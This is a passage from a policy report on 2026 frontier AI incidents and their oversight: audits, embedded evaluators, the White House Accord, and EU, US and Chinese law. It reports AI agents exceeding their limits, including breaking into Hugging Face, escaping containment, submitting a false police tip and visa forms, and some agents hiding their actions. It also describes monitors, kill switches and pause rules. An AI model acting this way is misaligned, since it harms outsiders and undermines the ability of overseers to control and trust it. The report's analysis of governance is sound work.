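| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it |
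| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI responded quickly once it understood the problem, taking about a day to trace the attack to its own models and another to announce it. But by the time of the alarm on 19 July, agents had had internet access for 11 days, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own.

Three of the failures on the STPA list occurred one after another. On 27 June nobody gave the stop command. The staff on call saw no need to intervene, perhaps because a hacking test produces activity that looks like an attack. The stop in early July ended too soon. Tests resumed after two days of repairs, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The stop on 20 July came too late, a week after the break-in had finished. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that leaders responsible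 for detection and response had not grasped their significance, so the people with the authority to stop the tests lacked the information they needed to use it.

Good evidence helped the investigation. OpenAI's responders had preserved files that the agents left on another company's service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that OpenAI and Hugging Face were studying the same attack.

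The clean-up shows that stopping AI models can take many steps, even on a company's own machines. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems and blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment. By 23 July, staff reported that every job using the prototype's family of models had ended, but six days later they found another version still running. OpenAI then moved the remaining copies to restricted storage.

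#### New rules for stopping, and a second failure

OpenAI has since made pausing work the default response to an unresolved alarm. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and specifying who may pause work, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

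The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although its staff made the estimate knowing what the monitors had to find. The one-hour deadline for a pause is also long, because agents working at the pace of that July weekend could take several hundred actions before it.

The changes slowed OpenAI's research. In August the company described a general slowdown while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Daily Maverick's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned run was on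 hold. Continuing this work let the company keep learning about its models but left some of the risk in place.

On 20 September another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training again. Two months of repairs had not prevented this. Deciding faster to stop a system is of little use if the kill switch doesn't work, so developers need to test their switches on running systems.

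### Anthropic's search for past incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in its records for similar cases. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

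Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but it still relied on the scan to detect the right signs and on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the transcripts it picked out.

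Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This gave managers who wanted their staff back a reason to finish the security work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead gives people time to judge whether an alarm is real, but more harm could occur while they decide. Anthropic's method suits tests well because a false alarm only interrupts a test. Automatically stopping an agent that is running a hospital's schedule could be dangerous.

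#### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted Claude's unintended actions on real websites into four kinds: running commands on a server without permission, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and exceeding the limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the four break-ins, but notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

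In one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

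The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Their complaint is fair because Anthropic couldn't take the tip back and only the police could have corrected a mistaken investigation, yet they had no way of knowing that an AI model had written the tip until the company told them.

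This failure was also harder to detect than a break-in. The model used a public form for roughly its intended purpose, so a monitor looking for attacks might not have flagged it. To recognise the problem, a monitor would have had to establish that Claude had no information about any murder and that the form led to real detectives.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures are in place, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what Claude could do might have prevented some of the cases. The company doesn't rely on clearer instructions alone, because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

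The suspension removes the immediate risk to outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. An agent that can't reach the real web may recognise more easily that it is being tested. The suspension also covers only evaluations, although some of Claude's unintended actions took place during internal use, as Southern (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

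## Checking developers from outside

The public learned of most of these incidents from the companies whose models caused them. Outside checks make the public less dependent on such disclosures. In an outside check, an independent organisation examines a developer's models, records or staff and reports its findings to people outside the developer's management.

### Why a developer's own report is weak evidence

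A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, and it sometimes reports unfavorable results. But it also decides what to look for, how to word the results and what to leave out, and a bad result can delay a product it wants to sell.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of AI progress is one of the company's thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, so the public wording was accurate but did not show how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR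 calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

An outsider's request can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's first search for past break-ins missed one, and staff found it only while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

Outside reviewers still have to trust the developer to some extent. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith, so such a review would not catch a developer that set out to mislead the reviewers.

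### Four kinds of outside check

| Check | Access needed | Who pays | What the public may read | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, preferably with a version that has no safeguards | Often donors or a government | Scores and main faults, without dangerous details | The developer, by repairing or delaying the model |
| Auditing procedures | Policies, logs, records of decisions, staff | Usually the developer | Often only the auditor's opinion and a description of its scope | The board, or customers who see the report |
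| Investigating an incident | The models involved, full transcripts, staff, training data | No standard arrangement | Findings, after the developer removes secrets | The developer, or a regulator or court if someone broke the law |
| Working inside the company | Roughly what an employee has, over a long period | No settled system | Repeated reports, with redactions | The developer's leaders |

Tests of a finished model can lead to quick repairs, as when OpenAI corrected the weak refusals SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But these tests usually come late and reveal little about how a company uses models it never releases.

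METR tried to fill that gap in May 2026 with its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the main result was 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

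METR relies on donations and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. But those companies give it free access to their models for both research and evaluations. Even a company that has never paid METR could therefore make METR's work harder by withdrawing this access if it disliked the conclusions.

An audit of procedures asks whether a company did what it promised. OpenAI, for example, now expects its staff to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. An auditor could take a sample of past alarms and compare the time of each one with the time when staff cleared it or stopped the work. Suppose that staff broke the rule for 5% of several thousand alarms. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one violation is:

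1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If staff broke the rule for only 0.5% of alarms, the chance of an auditor finding a violation among 60 randomly chosen alarms would fall to about 26%. If the company picks the 60 alarms itself, this calculation no longer applies, and the auditor may find nothing however many violations there were. Even a perfect record shows only that staff followed the rule, and the rule's thirty-minute limit may still be too long.

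Auditors can also lose their independence through other work for the same client, as when a firm assesses controls it helped design (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai's other example is a firm that accepts a narrow scope, leading customers to mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai's own company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but financial auditors have faced the same two problems for decades. Desai also describes a new service that combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated tests matter because a developer may change its model several times a year.

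### Six days at OpenAI

Investigators of an incident have to establish what the models did and why. METR wants to know, for instance, whether copies of a model colluded, whether they deceived people, and whether a particular round of training had rewarded similar behaviour. Investigators need to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough method is to retrain a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

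After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced it would work with METR on a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident". METR's investigators had six days on site. That is enough time to interview the main people and read many transcripts, but probably not to retrain a model to test what caused the behaviour.

The period an investigation covers can matter more than its length. The Decoder dates the start of the incident to 9 July. An investigation that covered events only from that date would leave out the warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July, which were OpenAI's chances to prevent the break-in. One that covered events only until the tests stopped on 20 July would miss the version of the model that staff found still running nine days later.

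OpenAI asked for an assessment of the models' behaviour, not of its own managers' decisions. An investigator could therefore explain exactly why the agents attacked Hugging Face without explaining why nobody stopped the tests in June.

The obvious criticism of these terms is that the company under investigation chose the investigator and defined the task. But METR had argued that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI was also still rebuilding the affected systems, and giving outsiders broad access would have added to the security team's work. METR's account was also unflattering to OpenAI. The chief executive of OpenAI's main rival cited it in September when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

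The defence is convincing for a first report but much weaker if no fuller investigation follows. A short visit also can't show whether the repairs will last. METR published its findings on 26 August, and another OpenAI model escaped from its training environment less than four weeks later.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can see such problems develop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside teams the same kind of ongoing access as employees, and called on governments to require this of its rivals. The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

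Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first team had started work. The team has six people from METR, who received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that this access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

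Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may tell the public about the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The first results were less open than these terms suggest. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a far broader range than the categories announced in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

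That is a respectable reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, and METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's on a difficult question, which is an improvement because METR has no product to sell. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would help further, and could disagree in public without revealing secrets.

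Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The arrangement with Accenture raises more questions about independence. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that such work has no settled funding system, and no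 standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions its contribution to AEF-1, a more general standard for outside evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff can watch, ask questions and publish, but Amodei's description of their role includes no power to stop a training run or a release.

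### Government testing institutes

Governments have their own testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers, and assesses foreign models.

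The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, tests frontier models and does broader research on safeguards and loss of control. It publishes free testing software called Inspect, which lets other researchers repeat evaluations. It relies on developers' cooperation for early access to their models.

These institutes can combine technical staff with knowledge from intelligence agencies, which private testers lack. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the US Center with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

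Neither institute's tests serve as a licence. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a US executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The government can still use other powers, as it did that month when an order about foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to take two models offline. A developer that cooperates with the testers therefore can't be sure that a good result will protect it from government action, or that a bad one will lead only to technical fixes.

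### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. The companies agreed on dates in December, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists.

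| Layer | Its task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
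| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company responds | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Under the timetable, each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the committee could hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting.

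The accord also has no enforcer. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Desai points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a friendly firm to examine one minor control and still meet the December deadline.

Under the accord, only the board committee has the task of making a company respond to the auditor. Its strength will depend on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who insisted on delaying a model against his wishes.

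A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows the companies' progress. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could provide the enforcement that is now missing, but only if it had legal powers.

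Despite these gaps, the accord commits six competitors to the same structure, and the public dates make it easy to see whether they have hired anyone. Judging the quality of the audits takes more information.

### Telling a real audit from a nominal one

- Who chose the auditor, and can the company dismiss it after a bad finding?
- Does the auditor have other business with the company, or did it help design the controls?
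- Did the auditor decide which records, models and dates to examine, including models in internal use?
- Could it run the models itself and speak to staff without a manager present?
- What did the company remove from the published report, and may the auditor object publicly?
- Who has to respond to a serious finding, by what date, and who can stop the work if they don't?

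## Making the controls binding in law

Companies can leave a voluntary pact such as the White House Accord whenever they like. A law removes that choice, but the laws on frontier AI give authorities very different powers. Some officials can only read what a company sends them, while others can take a model off the market.

| What an authority can do | EU | California and New York | US federal government | China |
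|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, and test the model itself | Mostly set reports | Yes, in investigations under other laws | Yes |
| Require a safety plan | Yes | Yes, and the company must publish it | No | A security assessment, for public services |
| Require incident reports | Yes | Yes, in narrow categories | No general duty | Yes, for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Fine | Yes | Yes | Only under other laws, such as export controls | Yes |
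| Block a release | Can restrict a model, but developers need no prior approval | No | No general power | Yes, for public services |
| Order a withdrawal | Yes | No | Export controls had this effect in June 2026 | Yes, for public services |

### The EU's duties and first cases

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, secure them against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

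The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market. The Code's duties cover a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show compliance by other means.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left these duties in place. Karray (2026) notes in *EU AI Act 2026* that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. It can also demand documents, test a model and order changes. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

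The first cases concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that full investigations could open that month.

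Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the two models behind them was an unreleased prototype. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

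Three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The EU would need staff who can check a company's training compute figures or test results. In the four months since it gained its powers, the Commission has asked questions and issued warnings. That is a reasonable start, but it has not yet used its stronger powers.

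### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company policies on capability thresholds therefore have some legal force, since a developer can be fined for ignoring its published policy. But the developer can rewrite the policy, and under SB 53 it then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

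| Rule | Deadline for a first incident report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
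| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, while California's maximum would be about $1 million. The state laws rely more on publicity and on the other consequences a company faces if it is caught lying to officials.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) attribute this to the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or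 worse.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face attack may have met some of these conditions. But the agents may simply have used every means available to finish their task, and an attack with limited losses is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need the details of an incident to decide whether the company had to report it.

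A milder case from 2026 would fall even further outside the definition. While Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody processed them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, and the White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, though no statute requires them to. Emil Michael is designing a reporting process for the task force, and three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

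GovAI recommends that companies report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. Because companies could reasonably complain about the paperwork, Arnold and Llerena would ask for short reports on many events and detailed reports on a few, and would let a company finish containing an incident before it writes the full account.

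GovAI also wants to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. If legislators draft this protection carelessly, it could undermine victims' right to compensation. A narrower version would spare a company the fine for a late or mistaken report but leave it liable for the harm.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. If he is right, inspectors who enforce ordinary computer security might prevent more attacks than new rules about deceptive models. Thallam still thinks Congress could set up a reporting regime, and without reports it would be hard to check his explanation of the cause.

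### China's approval of public services

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can order the company to suspend the service. Much of the assessment concerns what a model says, including on political subjects, and a model could pass it and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

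Other rules require companies to label AI-generated content and most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for AI risk assessment and supervision but sets no detailed duties for frontier models.

China still has no general AI law. The government included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use, whereas the interim measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

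### The US order that took two models offline

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies up to 30 days with a new model before its release, if the developer agrees. Agencies can use that time to look for dangerous abilities and prepare defences. The order explicitly does not create any licensing requirement.

Amodei thought this was too weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted the law to limit that power to cyber, biology, loss of control and automated research, and to protect companies against political favouritism. Axios covered the proposal on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

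Two days later the Commerce Department blocked two of his own company's models. It used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The order concerned access by foreign nationals, and US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when both people are in the United States. AI companies don't normally know their users' nationalities, so an order aimed at foreign nationals can shut out everyone. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide the same day.

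The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In the meantime, businesses that had built products on Fable had to find a substitute, and defenders who relied on Mythos to find software flaws could not use it, while attackers with other tools were unaffected.

Export controls let a government act quickly. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and the statute exempts most of its decisions from the usual court review. A company that disobeys risks criminal prosecution.

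OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. This was only a request, but a company would hesitate to refuse a government that can take its models off the market within a day.

#### Whether this amounts to licensing

An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. There is a good case for this view, since officials see models early, ask for changes to a release and have shown that they can enforce their wishes. A cautious developer will seek their approval whether or not the law requires it.

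But a real licensing system also benefits companies. An aircraft maker knows which tests it must pass, receives a decision with reasons, can appeal, and may sell the aircraft once it is approved. AI developers have no published standard, no deadline for an answer and no document that protects them afterwards. The Information reported that, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

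The arrangement is more accurately described as an informal veto. It can stop a dangerous model quickly, which the state laws cannot do. It can also stop a harmless model from a company the administration dislikes, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk three months before the Commerce Department's order.

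### Old laws and new lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has opened another route to binding controls. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

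The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard it doesn't use, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive, even if no law requires the safeguard. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order lasting up to 20 years and seek fines if the company breaks it. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, though it may also lead companies to promise less.

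Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported. Private plaintiffs under that law must normally show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits will also have to persuade a judge to define "most advanced" and to stop a whole line of research over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The companies, though, would find it awkward to call the danger imaginary after warning of it publicly.

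Ordinary liability works afterwards. If a company fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm, the victim can sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful. That reason weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose that a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $200 billion in damage:

Expected damage avoided: 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

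Expected payment avoided by a company with $20 billion: 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

In this example, which uses invented figures, the public would gain four times what the precaution costs, but the company saves money by skipping it. Victims must also prove where the harm came from.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

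- Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
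- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The power over training and internal use is the largest change from his June proposal, which dealt with deployment. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his condition that such decisions follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After June, he had personal experience of decisions made without such a process.

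A power to block releases also addresses a weakness in another federal proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation must test each model but can't block its release. If the Center misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the safeguard would depend on the Center having enough staff to test on time. The Institute thought that, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Amodei leaves open whether the testers should be government or private.

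#### Liability and state law

Amodei wants liability law to stay as it is. Companies would pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and complying with the new law would not protect them. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, and the calculation above supports this.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without putting any federal rules in place, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. Amodei wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on frontier safety but would accept preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

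Supporters of preemption point out that a developer sells the same model in every state and can't easily build fifty versions. So far, state laws on frontier safety conflict little. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, and a developer can satisfy their different deadlines by meeting the shortest. Their argument for preemption would be much stronger if one state banned a safeguard that another required.

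Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised to act on AI. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. One professor Stanton interviewed expects a veto, while another thinks Republicans may cooperate after seeing the results of inaction.

### Sacks's objection about fixed costs

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his complaint that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies with many small custom models cannot. In October he had objected more narrowly to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. Its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually cover "most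 of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) noted that leading models now use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many.

A rough estimate shows what this means for a start-up. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

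10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours, which cost about $14 million

A model at 10²⁷ would cost about $1.4 billion. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add less than 0.4% to that bill, but about 36% to the bill for a model at 10²⁵. Sacks is right that a threshold at 10²⁵ would burden companies far behind the frontier, and the burden would spread to more companies as chips got cheaper.

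Legislators can fix most of this by raising the threshold at which the rules apply. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Sacks himself said some of the October bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The charge of regulatory capture also doesn't fit some of Amodei's proposals well. A government power to halt internal training would most restrict the leading companies, which currently include Anthropic.

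Safety advocates reply that smaller models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, such as the Evo biology models. This is a good reason not to exempt models for size alone, but it doesn't justify requiring every small developer to do as much paperwork as a large one. A short test for dangerous abilities would cost much less than a full audit, and only models that failed it would have to meet the remaining requirements.

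### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer trains a model that can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. The developer decides never to sell the model but lets its researchers run hundreds of copies as agents, and so far nothing has gone wrong.

| Tool | What it could change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission could ask for documents and test the model, if the Act applies | The developer could argue that it doesn't; a recall would achieve nothing without customers |
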